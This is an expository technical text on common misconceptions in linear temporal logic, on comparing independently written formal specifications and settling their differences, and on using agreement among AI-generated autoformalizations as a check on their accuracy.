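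## Misreadings of temporal logic that separate authors share

Two authors can both define *person* correctly and still write the same wrong formula because they misread temporal logic in the same way. Researchers at Brown University began to study such misreadings after two of them heard a roboticist's talk on planning with LTL. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although many in the audience knew some LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies which mistakes people make with LTL and why.

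### Slips and misconceptions

A misconception is a wrong idea about the subject. Many mistakes are slips, which have simpler causes such as tiredness or pressing the wrong key.

Only misconceptions give us a reason to expect independent authors to write the same wrong formula. An author who types `stop U person` but meant `stop U clear` has made a slip, and since a formula has many places for slips, a second author has no particular reason to make the same one. But an author who believes that U allows an endless wait will write U wherever W is needed, and so will everyone else who believes this. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a particular slip adds very little to the difficulty of any trace, while a misconception that 30 percent of authors hold can add as much as 0.3 to the difficulty of every trace on which it changes the verdict.

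A single wrong formula doesn't show which kind of mistake produced it. To find out, a researcher has to hear the author's reasoning or see the author repeat the mistake.

### Four rounds of surveys

Greenman and colleagues surveyed four groups over two years. In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote test questions and answered one another's. Software selected which questions to show next, favouring those that had already produced disagreement. This helped reveal difficulties that experts might not have thought to test. The answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions, and the researchers used the later rounds to test whether they were real.

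In the second round, 57 students translated five English sentences about a panel of coloured lights into LTL, such as "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row." In the third, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, most of them in formal methods, each translated two of the five sentences. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud while answering similar questions about a locomotive. Participants in these three rounds also translated formulas into English and judged whether given traces satisfied formulas.

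Two members of the team sorted the wrong formulas by type of mistake. They labelled small batches separately, compared their labels and revised their rules, and did this eight times. On a final test of 28 formulas their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91. (A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.)

| Wrong answers | Students, round 2 | Researchers, round 3 | Students, round 4 |
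|---|---|---|---|
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them. The most common mistake was a missing "always", which appeared in 47 of about 134 wrong formulas in the second round, 7 of 16 in the third and 10 of 26 in the fourth.

The second-round figure includes 18 formulas that would have been right on another reasonable reading of the English. After Greenman and colleagues reworded some sentences, the fourth round had no such formulas but the same error rate, so ambiguous wording can't be the main cause. Participants had no tool to show them what their formulas meant, which may have made the error rates higher than in practice, but the sentences were much simpler than most industrial requirements.

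### What people believe the formulas mean

Author C's formula for the robot arm, `person implies (stop U clear)`, contains the most common mistake. Without a G in front, it applies only if someone is in the zone in the first state. If the zone starts empty, the arm can keep moving after someone walks in without violating the formula. Greenman and colleagues call this mistake "implicit G", because the author seems to assume an "always" that the formula omits.

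Some of these mistakes may come partly from English. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, by Gordon, notes that "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single occasion or what the door does every time. The safety engineer's sentence, "When a person enters the zone, the arm stops", has the same form. Gordon re-examined the wrong formulas from the third and fourth rounds and found that ordinary English usage could at least partly explain 12 of the 15 written by researchers and 12 of the 25 written by students. One person did all the labelling, and some of these mistakes may have been slips. But if Gordon is right, authors who learned logic from different teachers could still leave out the same G because they share a language.

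The "weak until" misconception is the belief that `stop U clear` allows the zone never to become clear, which is true of W, not U. About half of the students in the second round and nine of the eleven in the fourth showed signs of it, as did a few researchers. Author A may have had this misconception, in which case A meant to let a visitor stay for ever but wrote a formula that forbids it. A second author with the same misconception would write the same formula, and the two would agree on both the formula and their misreading of it.

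People with the "exclusive until" misconception believe that in `x U y`, x has to become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about this research (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would take this to mean that the motor then stops, which in LTL is `on U (dest and not on)`. Someone who thinks U already includes the stopping will write `on U dest`, which allows the motor to keep running.

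In the 2022 surveys, this misconception appeared 21 times when people translated formulas into English but never when they wrote formulas. Weak until was also rare in written formulas. The five sentences may have given people few chances to make these mistakes. There is good evidence that people misread "until", but much less about how often this leads two authors to write the same wrong formula.

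The last common mistake is to state the right condition at the wrong moment, or "bad state index". One survey sentence required the red light to be on in exactly one state. A correct formula is `(not red) U (red and X(G(not red)))`, in which the light stays off until it comes on and, from the next state, is off for ever. One researcher left out the X:

`(not red) U (red and G(not red))`

No trace can satisfy this formula, because the light would have to be on and off in the same state. Software could therefore flag it even if every author made the same mistake. Gordon again sees the influence of English, where "and" often means "and then", as in "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset".

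### Experts, novices and the LTL Tutor

In their 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues gave similar questions to people at several levels of experience. Some questions concerned finite traces, which end after some number of states. Two classes in a British university course that used finite-trace logic got 21 and 25 percent of their written formulas wrong. Attendees of a research symposium on that logic got 34 percent wrong. Novices at an American university got 66 percent wrong before a lecture on LTL and 63 percent wrong afterwards, when the questions were harder.

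The symposium figure doesn't mean that experts know less than students. The organizers gave the experts 15 minutes during a conference, and each expert received two of the five writing questions, chosen at random. They also had to write every formula twice, once for infinite traces and once for finite ones, so one misunderstanding could count as two errors. Still, they were specialists and the sentences were short.

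*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes the LTL Tutor, a free website that collected a different kind of answer from more people. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 percent of them wrongly. Implicit G accounted for 29 percent of the wrong answers. In another 24 percent, people expected a formula to require more than it does, for instance expecting F x to determine what happens before x. Misuse of G, F or U accounted for 19 percent.

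The tutor's users choose from a list instead of writing their own formulas. Software generates the wrong options by applying a rewriting rule for each misconception to the correct formula. For example, the rule for implicit G deletes a G. The tutor's statistics therefore show which of these misconceptions users tend to choose, but not how varied their mistakes would be if they could write anything.

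### How often would two authors agree on a wrong formula?

We can treat everyone who translated the same survey sentence as an author working separately on one requirement. Suppose author A's formula is wrong, and a mechanical comparison can detect any difference in meaning between A's formula and B's. A's mistake then stays hidden only if B is also wrong and B's formula is equivalent to A's. Let e be the probability that B is wrong, and s the probability that two wrong formulas are equivalent. The chance that B fails to expose A's mistake is

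e × s

The researchers' error rate in 2022 gives e = 0.28. There is no such figure for s. If we assume s is 0.5, B misses 14 percent of A's mistakes. On a sentence where e is 0.6, roughly the novices' error rate in 2024, B misses 30 percent.

The project only sees whether the two formulas agree, so it also needs to know how often an agreed formula is wrong. Both authors are right with probability (1 − e)², and they agree on a wrong formula with probability e²s. The table gives results for the assumed s of 0.5 and for a lower value:

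| | e = 0.28 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| B misses A's mistake, if s = 0.2 | 6% | 12% |
| B misses A's mistake, if s = 0.5 | 14% | 30% |
| An agreed formula is wrong, if s = 0.2 | 3% | 31% |
| An agreed formula is wrong, if s = 0.5 | 7% | 53% |

If the authors are as good as the researchers, agreement reduces the chance of a wrong formula from 28 percent to 7 percent or less. On the harder sentence with s = 0.5, it reduces the chance only from 60 to 53 percent. Comparison is still useful there because the authors would disagree about two times in three.

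These figures assume that every sentence is equally hard. If the researchers' error rate were 6 percent on half of the sentences and 50 percent on the rest, the average would still be 28 percent. But most of A's mistakes would be on the hard sentences, and B would also be wrong in 45 percent of all the cases where A was wrong. The right value of e is the error rate on the particular sentence, which a project won't normally know.

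### Do wrong answers really match?

We can't read s directly from the misconception labels, because two formulas with the same label may have different meanings. For example, a requirement might be that after any alarm the arm stays still forever, written `G(alarm implies G(stop))`. One author might leave out the inner G and write `G(alarm implies stop)`, while another might leave out the outer one and write `alarm implies G(stop)`. Both have made the implicit G mistake, but comparing their formulas would expose it. Greenman and colleagues also warn of the opposite case, where different misconceptions produce equivalent wrong formulas.

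Two labels drawn at random from the second-round students' wrong formulas would match only about 18 percent of the time. This figure pools all five sentences, and matches should be more common for a single sentence, where fewer kinds of mistake are possible.

Some sentences do lead many people to the same formula. For "Red is on exactly once", a popular wrong answer in the 2024 study was

`F(red and X(G(not red)))`

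This requires the light to be on at some moment and stay off afterward, but the light could have been on any number of times before. Fourteen people gave an answer like this, including four symposium attendees. Each attendee saw two of the five writing questions, so only about ten would have seen this one. If author A were one of the four, another attendee picked at random from the ten would have had a one in three chance of making the same mistake, more than twice the estimate of 14 percent. Four researchers and 15 students made similar mistakes about F in the 2022 surveys, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

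Eight of 31 novices made another shared mistake when asked to write that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row. They wrote something like `G(not X(X(X(red))))`, apparently taking the three X's to cover three states, but the X's together refer only to the state three steps ahead. The formula therefore forbids the light from being on from the fourth state onward. If one novice made this mistake, another chosen at random from the remaining 30 had a 23 percent chance of having made it too.

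These are conspicuous cases, so they probably overstate s for an ordinary sentence. The talk by Prasad and colleagues offers a less selective check. For a later experiment, they used the survey answers as three lists of candidate formulas, with nine, seven and three entries. If each list was complete, had exactly one correct formula and contained no two equivalent formulas, there were eight, six and two distinct wrong answers. Two people's wrong answers would match least often if people were spread evenly over these, so s would be at least about 13, 17 and 50 percent.

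Data from other formal languages suggest that wrong answers can vary much more. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) uses students' attempts at exercises in Alloy, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. After grouping equivalent formulas, the researchers found 33 to 312 different wrong versions of each requirement, averaging 137. A few versions could still account for most of the attempts. In *Identifying and Explaining (Non-)Equivalence of First-Order Logic Formulas* (2026), 98,315 wrong attempts at logic exercises contained 34,140 distinct formulas, so each appeared about three times on average. Some of the repeats may come from students resubmitting the same formula.

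On this evidence, 0.5 looks high for a typical LTL sentence but plausible for a sentence with one tempting mistake. *Accepted Artifact for Little Tricky Logic* (2022) and *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) contain the labelled answers from the two studies. Software can decide whether any two LTL formulas are equivalent, so it should be easy to get better estimates by calculating s separately for each sentence.

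### Making wrong answers less alike

Lowering s requires removing the mistakes that many authors share, even if the scattered ones remain. Ordinary checks may remove the scattered mistakes and leave the shared ones. A syntax checker catches a missing bracket but accepts author C's formula, so the wrong formulas that remain are fewer but more alike. Knight and Leveson suspected that compilers and tests had done the same to their programs.

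Training aimed at misconceptions should help more. After a user of the LTL Tutor gets at least five questions wrong, the website describes the misconception that best fits the mistakes, explains why it is wrong and gives an example. It also chooses later questions to test the same point. If this works, users' remaining mistakes should mostly be slips, which rarely coincide.

The evidence that teaching has this effect is thin. One of the British classes answered 92 percent of the ordinary LTL questions correctly after a single lecture, but its students were advanced. Among the American novices, eight of 31 people made the mistake with three X's at first, and three of 24 made it after a lecture and an earlier homework. Neither comparison had a control group.

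Cunha, Macedo and colleagues, in *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, ran a randomized experiment with 85 students learning Alloy. Some saw where their mistake was, some saw a counterexample, some read a description of what their formula meant, and a control group received no hints. Only the first kind of hint improved results at the time, and none made a significant difference a week later. These hints concerned individual formulas rather than misconceptions, so the tutor's method might do better, but an author who has corrected a mistake once may still make it again.

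Two authors who take the same course may also learn the same mistake from the teacher, as the roboticist's audience could have. Gordon recommends teaching people about the habits of English that mislead them, and this could help authors whatever logic course they took. Gordon expects AI translators to have similar weak points.

Some mistakes depend on the notation, so authors who use different notations are less likely to share them. In the second round of the 2022 surveys, students used Electrum, an extension of Alloy that writes LTL's X as `after`. Some wrote `red after (not red)`, perhaps thinking that it put the two conditions in order. Electrum silently inserted an "and", so the formula meant "red is on now, and off in the next state". An author who used X would probably not have made this mistake. The course later renamed the operator `next_state`, and Alloy's board agreed to change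 the rule so that such formulas would cause an error. The other misconceptions appeared in both notations, so a project can't rely on a change of notation to remove them.

The second person could also avoid formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reports that having people judge concrete examples works significantly better than having them judge candidate formulas. A machine operator who has never heard of U can still say whether the arm may stand still all afternoon while someone repairs the floor. The operator may answer wrongly, but not because they misread "until" in LTL.

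## Comparing two formal specifications and settling the difference

If two authors have written formal specifications for the same requirement, software can search for an example on which the specifications differ. For LTL, this search is largely automatic. The client still has to judge the example, but can do so without being able to read either specification.

### A dual specification from 1981

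*Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process* (Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues, 1981) describes a pilot project with features typical of the software that protects nuclear power plants. The team independently developed two sets of specifications in a formal language, checked them against the functional requirements, looked for inconsistencies and gaps, and then compared the two sets.

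This comparison used a form of symbolic execution, which means working through a specification with symbols in place of numbers. Suppose one author wrote that the reactor shuts down when its temperature reaches 300 degrees, and the other wrote that it shuts down when the temperature exceeds 300. An ordinary test would expose the difference only if it used exactly 300 as the temperature. With a symbol t for the temperature, the conditions become t ≥ 300 and t > 300, and software can work out that they differ only at t = 300.

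Knight and Leveson show that this method worked, but they don't describe the faults the team found and repaired or say how many there were. They also point out that when the team later tested the two programs, it treated matching outputs as correct, so those tests could not reveal a shared mistake.

### How software finds a distinguishing trace

Software can compare two LTL formulas only if they use the same basic statements. If one author wrote *stop* and the other wrote *moving*, somebody has to record that *stop* means "not *moving*". The authors also have to agree on how much time passes between consecutive states, because the meaning of X, the "next state" operator, depends on it.

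Matching the vocabularies can hide a disagreement. If one author's *person* includes the cleaner who reaches over the painted line and the other's doesn't, comparing the formulas won't reveal the difference, so the authors also have to compare their definitions in ordinary language.

Once formulas A and B share a vocabulary, the software looks for a distinguishing trace, which is a trace that one formula allows and the other forbids. Any such trace satisfies either `A and not B` or `B and not A`. The software checks whether each of these combinations is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it:

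- If neither is satisfiable, A and B are equivalent.
- If only `B and not A` is satisfiable, A is stricter than B.
- If both are satisfiable, each formula allows something that the other forbids.

To check a combination, the software translates it into a Büchi automaton, a network of nodes and arrows in which some nodes are marked. Each arrow is labelled with the basic statements that must be true for a trace to follow it. A trace satisfies the formula if it can follow the arrows from the starting node and keep returning to marked nodes forever.

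The software therefore looks for a route from the starting node to a loop that contains a marked node. Following the route once and then repeating the loop forever gives a distinguishing trace. The trace is infinite, but the software can describe it in a few lines by listing the states on the route and in the loop. If no such route exists, no trace satisfies the combination.

The free tool Spot can compare two formulas. The LTL Tutor, a teaching website by Prasad and colleagues, uses Spot to translate formulas into automata and read traces off them. When a user chooses a wrong formula, the website gives a concrete example of why it is wrong and explains how it relates to the correct one. Two authors need the same information about each other's formulas, except that neither formula is known to be correct. Model checkers such as NuSMV can also compare formulas if the user gives them a model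 in which the basic statements can change freely.

### The three robot-arm formulas

The three authors who formalized "when a person enters the zone, the arm stops until the zone is clear" wrote:

- A: `G(person implies (stop U clear))`
- B: `G(person implies (stop W clear))`
- C: `person implies (stop U clear)`

No trace satisfies `A and not B`, because `stop W clear` is true whenever `stop U clear` is. But some traces satisfy `B and not A`. In the simplest one, someone is in the zone, the zone is not clear and the arm is standing still, and this state repeats forever.

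The authors can also ask whether this is the only kind of difference between A and B. The following formula describes it in general, as a moment when someone is in the zone and from which the arm never moves and the zone never clears:

`F(person and G(stop and not clear))`

The software finds no trace that satisfies `B and not A` but violates this formula, so one question to the client should settle the whole difference between A and B.

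Author C's formula lacks the G, so it differs from both of the others when someone enters later. Comparing all three formulas gives three kinds of disagreement:

| Trace | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless visit: someone is in the zone from the start and never leaves, and the arm never moves | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Late entry: the zone is empty at first, then someone walks in and the arm keeps moving | forbids | forbids | allows |
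| Late endless visit: the zone is empty at first, then someone walks in and never leaves, and the arm stops at once for good | forbids | allows | allows |

The comparison doesn't report the damaged sensor, because all three formulas allow the arm to keep moving when *person* and *clear* are both true.

The software also treats *person* and *clear* as unrelated statements. For `B and not A` it might return a trace in which *person* is true once and then neither *person* nor *clear* is ever true again. An engineer may dismiss this as nonsense and add a rule that the zone is clear exactly when nobody is in it. The rule makes the traces easier to read, but it also excludes every history in which the sensor reports both or neither. A sensor that lost power might produce such a trace, so it helps to ask what could cause an odd trace before ruling it out.

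### Computational cost and undecidable logics

LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula. The robot arm's formulas are short enough that the check takes a fraction of a second.

A project with hundreds of requirements may have to compare them one at a time. This shows which requirement is in dispute, but it can produce false alarms if the authors divided the material differently, for example if one covered stopping and restarting in a single formula and the other wrote two.

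Some more expressive languages have no algorithm that can decide, for every pair of specifications, whether the two are equivalent. One is first-order logic, which can make statements about all the members of an unlimited collection. A program that searches for a proof that two first-order formulas are equivalent will eventually find one if they are, but may search for ever if they differ.

Alloy keeps its search finite by checking only small cases, such as every possible factory with up to five arms and five people. Any difference it finds is real, but if it finds none, the specifications may still differ for a factory with six arms.

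Time limits cause similar trouble. Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic to measured quantities, such as the distance between a person and the arm, and to times in seconds. If time is continuous and a formula can require one event exactly one second after another, equivalence is undecidable in general. Engineers can avoid this by sampling the signals at fixed intervals, but then they may miss a difference. At ten samples a second, "the arm stops within 0.5 seconds" and "the arm stops within 0.55 seconds" allow the same sampled traces.

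### Deciding what a disagreement means

Adjudication means deciding which version, if any, is right when versions disagree. A distinguishing trace may come from an error in one specification, an ambiguity in the requirement, or a choice the client is happy to leave open.

The late entry is an error. Nobody wants the arm to keep moving when a person walks in, and author C would probably notice the missing G as soon as they saw the trace. Authors can settle many such cases without taking up the client's time.

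The two specifications disagree about the endless visit because the safety engineer's sentence is ambiguous, so rereading it won't help. A technical argument for B is that the controller can stop the arm but can't make a visitor leave, so no controller could guarantee A. However, only the owner can say whether a visitor may block production indefinitely. If not, the factory needs something else, such as an alarm that calls the visitor out, and a requirement for the alarm.

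Bishop notes that in reactor protection, shutting down and carrying on are both acceptable when conditions are right at the limit, and a small discrepancy between programs only causes a short delay until conditions change. If two specifications differ in such a case, the best correction may be to state that either action is allowed.

Investigators may not be able to classify a disagreement even after studying it closely. In the re-run of PODS, the reactor software project, one of the two faults that the first comparison missed was a minor computation error within the specified tolerance, and the other might not have been a fault at all. Bishop suggests that software engineers could make more use of tolerances, as other engineers do.

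#### How well people judge traces

The result depends on the person who judges the trace. The LTL Tutor's users answered 23 percent of its questions wrongly, but this figure is only loosely relevant because it combines questions about traces with questions about choosing a formula. The trace questions also ask whether a trace satisfies a given formula, whereas a client only has to decide whether a trace is acceptable. Still, a long table of true and false values could confuse a client.

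The authors need to understand both the trace and the formula. If author A doesn't see why the formula forbids the endless visit, a tool like the LTL Tutor's "stepper" can help. It goes through a trace one state at a time and shows which parts of the formula are true in each state. In the endless visit, *clear* is false in every state, so `stop U clear` is too. An author who expected U to allow an endless wait would see the mistake there.

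A project can also check the client's answers for consistency. The endless visit and the late endless visit pose the client the same question, because it shouldn't matter whether the visitor was already there when the system started. If the client accepts one and rejects the other, somebody should ask why. The client may have misread a trace or have a reason that nobody has written down.

#### The winner may also be wrong

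When two formulas disagree about a trace, exactly one of them is right about it, though that formula may still be wrong about other traces. Suppose a project had only authors A and C. The software would show them the late entry, the client would reject it, and the project would adopt A's formula. But the client might well accept the endless visit, which would never appear in the comparison because both formulas forbid it.

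The error rates from the LTL surveys give a rough idea of how often both authors are wrong when they disagree. If each author is wrong 28 percent of the time, and two wrong formulas are equivalent 20 to 50 percent of the time, then both authors are wrong in about 9 to 13 percent of their disagreements. A client who has just settled a disagreement should therefore look at some other traces that the chosen formula allows or forbids.

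### Why voting is worse than examining every disagreement

With three specifications, a project could let the majority decide without consulting the client. Experience with back-to-back testing, in which testers run several programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, suggests that this would miss faults. By Bishop's figures, the PODS re-run, which examined every disagreement, found 94 percent of the known faults. Of the two studies that required a majority, the one on the launch interceptor programs found 67 percent, and an earlier one by Leveson and Shimeall found 46 percent.

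Voting among three programs fails when two share a fault and outvote the third, or when all three are wrong in different ways and there is no majority. In either case, someone who examined the disagreement might find the fault.

The voting rule probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The PODS researchers also retested their programs after each round of repairs, which can expose faults that the repaired ones had hidden. The studies also used different programs and different methods of finding the faults that comparison had missed. When researchers search harder by other methods, they find more of these faults, so comparison accounts for a smaller share of the known faults and looks less effective.

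Despite the lower figures, voting was not a poor way to find faults. On the launch interceptor programs, it found as many faults as methods that took more labour. In the earlier study, it did as well as any of the alternatives. *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) compared voting with four other techniques: checks built into the running program, systematic testing, careful reading of the code, and automatic analysis of how data moves through it.

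#### A majority can produce a specification that nobody wrote

Voting can also produce a specification that none of the authors wrote. Suppose the project accepts a trace whenever at least two of the three robot-arm formulas allow it. Two formulas reject the endless visit, and two allow the late endless visit. The resulting specification lets the arm wait for ever for a visitor who arrives later, but not for one who was there from the start. It's hard to imagine anyone wanting this. Author C's vote for the late endless visit came from the missing G, not from a considered judgement.

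Bishop describes a related problem with outputs. The signals in a railway system have to be consistent with one another, so voting on each signal separately isn't enough. Suppose a junction can safely take any two of three trains but not all three, and each of three programs holds back a different train. Every train then has two votes to proceed, so a signal-by-signal vote would send all three.

#### Two specifications and a judge, or three and a vote

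Bishop's calculation for pairs and triples of programs shows how much a good judge is worth. Let p be the probability that a version is correct, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong versions are wrong in the same way. A vote among three fails if at least two are wrong, which has probability

1 − p²(3 − 2p) = (1 − p)²(1 + 2p)

Bishop compares this with a fail-safe pair, in which any disagreement makes the system take a safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. The pair fails only if both versions are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The vote is therefore 1 + 2p times as likely to fail as the pair, which is at most three times as likely.

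When two specifications disagree, asking the client which is right takes the place of the safe action. If each author is right 72 percent of the time, as the researchers in the 2022 LTL survey were, a vote among three authors gives the wrong result on 19 percent of requirements. With two authors and a client who always settles disagreements correctly, the result is wrong on 8 percent.

Examining the disagreements takes time. On the same assumptions, the two authors would disagree about 40 percent of the requirements. Many disagreements would come from slips that an author could correct on seeing the trace, but the client would have to consider the rest. A tired client may start to approve whatever appears on the screen, and the figure of 8 percent would then be too low.

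## Agreement among formalizations written by AI models

Two human authors cost twice as much as one, and both need the client's time. An AI model can translate the same requirement into a formula ten times for very little money. Researchers call such translation autoformalization. Any one translation may be wrong, so Amazon and several research groups collect multiple translations and treat agreement among them as a sign that the formula is right.

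### From ten translations to one formula

The procedure usually goes like this:

1. An engineer or a model fixes the vocabulary, such as *person*, *stop* and *clear*, for every translation to use.
2. One or more models translate the requirement several times, in separate sessions.
3. Software groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, using the same kind of check that compares the work of two human authors.
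4. The project accepts a formula from the largest group, or accepts one only if all the translations agree. Some projects set a threshold in between.
5. A person deals with the rest.

Suppose a model translates the safety engineer's sentence about the robot arm ten times and writes author A's formula six times, author B's three times and author C's once. A project that adopts the most common formula will choose A's without asking the owner whether a visitor may stay for ever, whereas a project that requires all ten translations to agree will have to ask.

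Without the first step, models invent their own vocabularies. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four attempts to formalize a question that compares Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. The attempts use different variable names and different made-up figures. In one program the two numbers are 16 and 1, and in another they are at least 1,000,000 and at most 500,000. Software would put these two programs in separate groups, although both contain the same comparison.

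Formulas can't be grouped reliably by how they are written. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements into LTL five times each. GPT-5.2 was the least consistent by a score that compares how formulas are written, but it was the most accurate, at 83 percent. Some of its formulas were written differently but meant the same thing. In 2024, Li and colleagues grouped translations of mathematical statements by logical equivalence instead.

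Checking equivalence is harder in Lean than in LTL because the software has to find a proof, and it often fails. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) could prove equivalence for only 113 of 183 pairs of translations that had passed their checks. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) reports that its method recognized 56.5 percent of the equivalent pairs in one set and wrongly accepted 0.1 percent of the inequivalent ones. A missed equivalence splits a group of equivalent translations, which makes more work for the person but doesn't create false agreement.

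Translating a specification repeatedly with one model shows how consistently the model interprets it. If the model's training favours a misreading, it may produce that misreading every time, as a logician with a misconception would. Comparing translations from different models can help correct errors only where the models tend to make different ones.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes an Amazon Web Services product that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. AI models first turn the policy document into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for programs that solve logical constraints. When a customer asks the chatbot something, three models separately translate the question and answer into logical claims, such as that a passenger who was denied boarding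 gets a refund. A solver then counts how many of the three translations imply each claim. By default, the service checks a claim against the rules only if all three imply it. Otherwise it returns two of the translations and a situation in which they differ.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each:

| Rule | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision |
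|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| All three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |

Precision is the share of approved answers that were correct. An and colleagues define soundness as the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Dropping the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 wrong ones instead of 10, so most of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

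A simpler method, in which a single model read the policy and reasoned at length before giving a verdict, was nearly as precise. It approved 622 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, a precision of 92.7 percent. An and colleagues prefer the stricter service because a chatbot can revise a refused answer or pass the customer to an employee, whereas a wrong approval can do real harm.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", a figure that may come from other tests. In An and colleagues' benchmark, the service approved 15 percent of the correct responses when all three translations had to agree, while its soundness exceeded 99 percent.

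The three translators also share one formalization of the policy. The service produces it before any questions arrive, so a mistake in the rules affects every later check. N-version programming has the same weakness when all the teams start from one specification.

### Precision and coverage

Coverage is the share of requirements for which the method accepts a formula. A made-up example shows how coverage and precision change as the rule gets stricter. Of 1,000 requirements, 950 are ordinary. Each translation of an ordinary requirement has a 90 percent chance of being right, and the mistakes are slips that never match. The other 50 requirements contain a phrase that every translation gets wrong in the same way.

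| Rule | Right formulas accepted | Wrong formulas accepted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a single translation | 855 | 145 | 86% | 100% |
| Two of three agree | 923 | 50 | 95% | 97% |
| All three agree | 693 | 50 | 93% | 74% |
| All five agree | 561 | 50 | 92% | 61% |

Requiring all three translations to match raises precision from 86 to 93 percent and reduces coverage to 74 percent. All 50 shared misreadings pass under every rule. Requiring two matching translations already removes every slip, so stricter rules discard only correct formulas here, and precision falls slightly. With real translations, wrong formulas sometimes match, often because a phrase is misread in some translations but not others. A stricter rule then removes errors too, as it did in Amazon's test.

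### When the largest group is wrong

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate 64 rules for configuring AWS cloud services into SMT-LIB. For 44 rules, all the candidate translations were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert determined what each rule allowed by setting up conforming and violating configurations on AWS. The largest group of equivalent translations was right for eight of these rules, too strict for seven and too lax for five. These figures cover only the 20 disputed rules, so they don't show how often unanimous candidates were wrong.

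One of the rules required all methods of a web interface to have logging enabled. Ten translations fell into four groups:

- Four said that any method present must have logging.
- Three said that there must be at least one method, and that every method must have logging.
- The remaining three formed two smaller groups.

The formalizations disagreed about an interface with no methods, a case the English sentence doesn't cover. AWS treats such an interface as a violation, so the largest group was too lax and the second largest was right.

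Some researchers summarize such a split by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the translations. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 3.3 if all ten differ. For the logging rule it is 1.85, which shows that the translations disagree but not what they disagree about. The client would learn much more from a concrete interface with no methods.

Acar and Goldweber's method starts from the strictest group of formulas and moves to a laxer one only if the model judges that the newly allowed cases still satisfy the English rule. On the 20 disputed rules, the method was right 18 times, too strict twice and never too lax. When the same model judged each candidate separately, the result was too lax in five cases, and in six the model rejected every candidate. Small questions about how formulas differ seem easier to answer than a general question about whether a formula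 is right.

A selection method can only choose among the formulas that were written. In a larger test with 152 disputed statements, Acar and Goldweber found ten for which every candidate was too lax. They inspected only the cases that the model had flagged, so there may have been more. They also warn that the same model wrote the candidates, judged them and audited the results, so it could have misread a statement the same way each time.

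With weaker models, choosing a translation from the largest group of agreeing translations barely improves accuracy. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) sampled ten translations of each logic problem from a small model they had trained on a larger model's output. A random translation was right 24.1 percent of the time, and one from the largest group 25.9 percent. The published percentages fit a test of 108 problems, which would make the gain two problems. For 69 percent of the problems, none of the ten translations was right.

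Their training procedure uses the largest group from the vote only when entropy is low. At medium entropy, a model chooses between the two largest groups. At high entropy, the procedure tries to combine the top translations or discards the example.

### Refusing doubtful translations into temporal logic

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can decline to translate an English instruction into a formula. The system samples five translations and measures the size of the largest group that agree. One model then turns the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The system accepts or declines by comparing the average of the two scores with a cutoff, which Wang and colleagues set using examples with known correct formulas.

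GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic (STL) and got nearly half of them wrong by the benchmark's standard. The error rate was 78 percent when its five translations of an instruction disagreed and 37.5 percent when they agreed. The translations were unanimous but wrong on about 27 percent of the instructions, which accounts for more than half of all errors. Some of these errors may be legitimate readings, since the benchmark pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

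The system limits the chance that a random input leads to an accepted wrong formula. With the limit at 10 percent, the system could accept nothing in STL using the group score alone, because even the unanimous translations contained too many errors. Using the combined score, it accepted 34.7 percent of inputs. The limit applies to all inputs, including refused ones, so if wrong acceptances reach 10 percent, about 29 percent of the accepted formulas are wrong. In ordinary LTL, the error rate was so high that the system refused everything at this limit.

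Checking for agreement worked much better with SpaTiaL, a language for arranging objects in space and time, where a specially trained model had an error rate of only about 15 percent. Agreement is more useful when the model already translates well.

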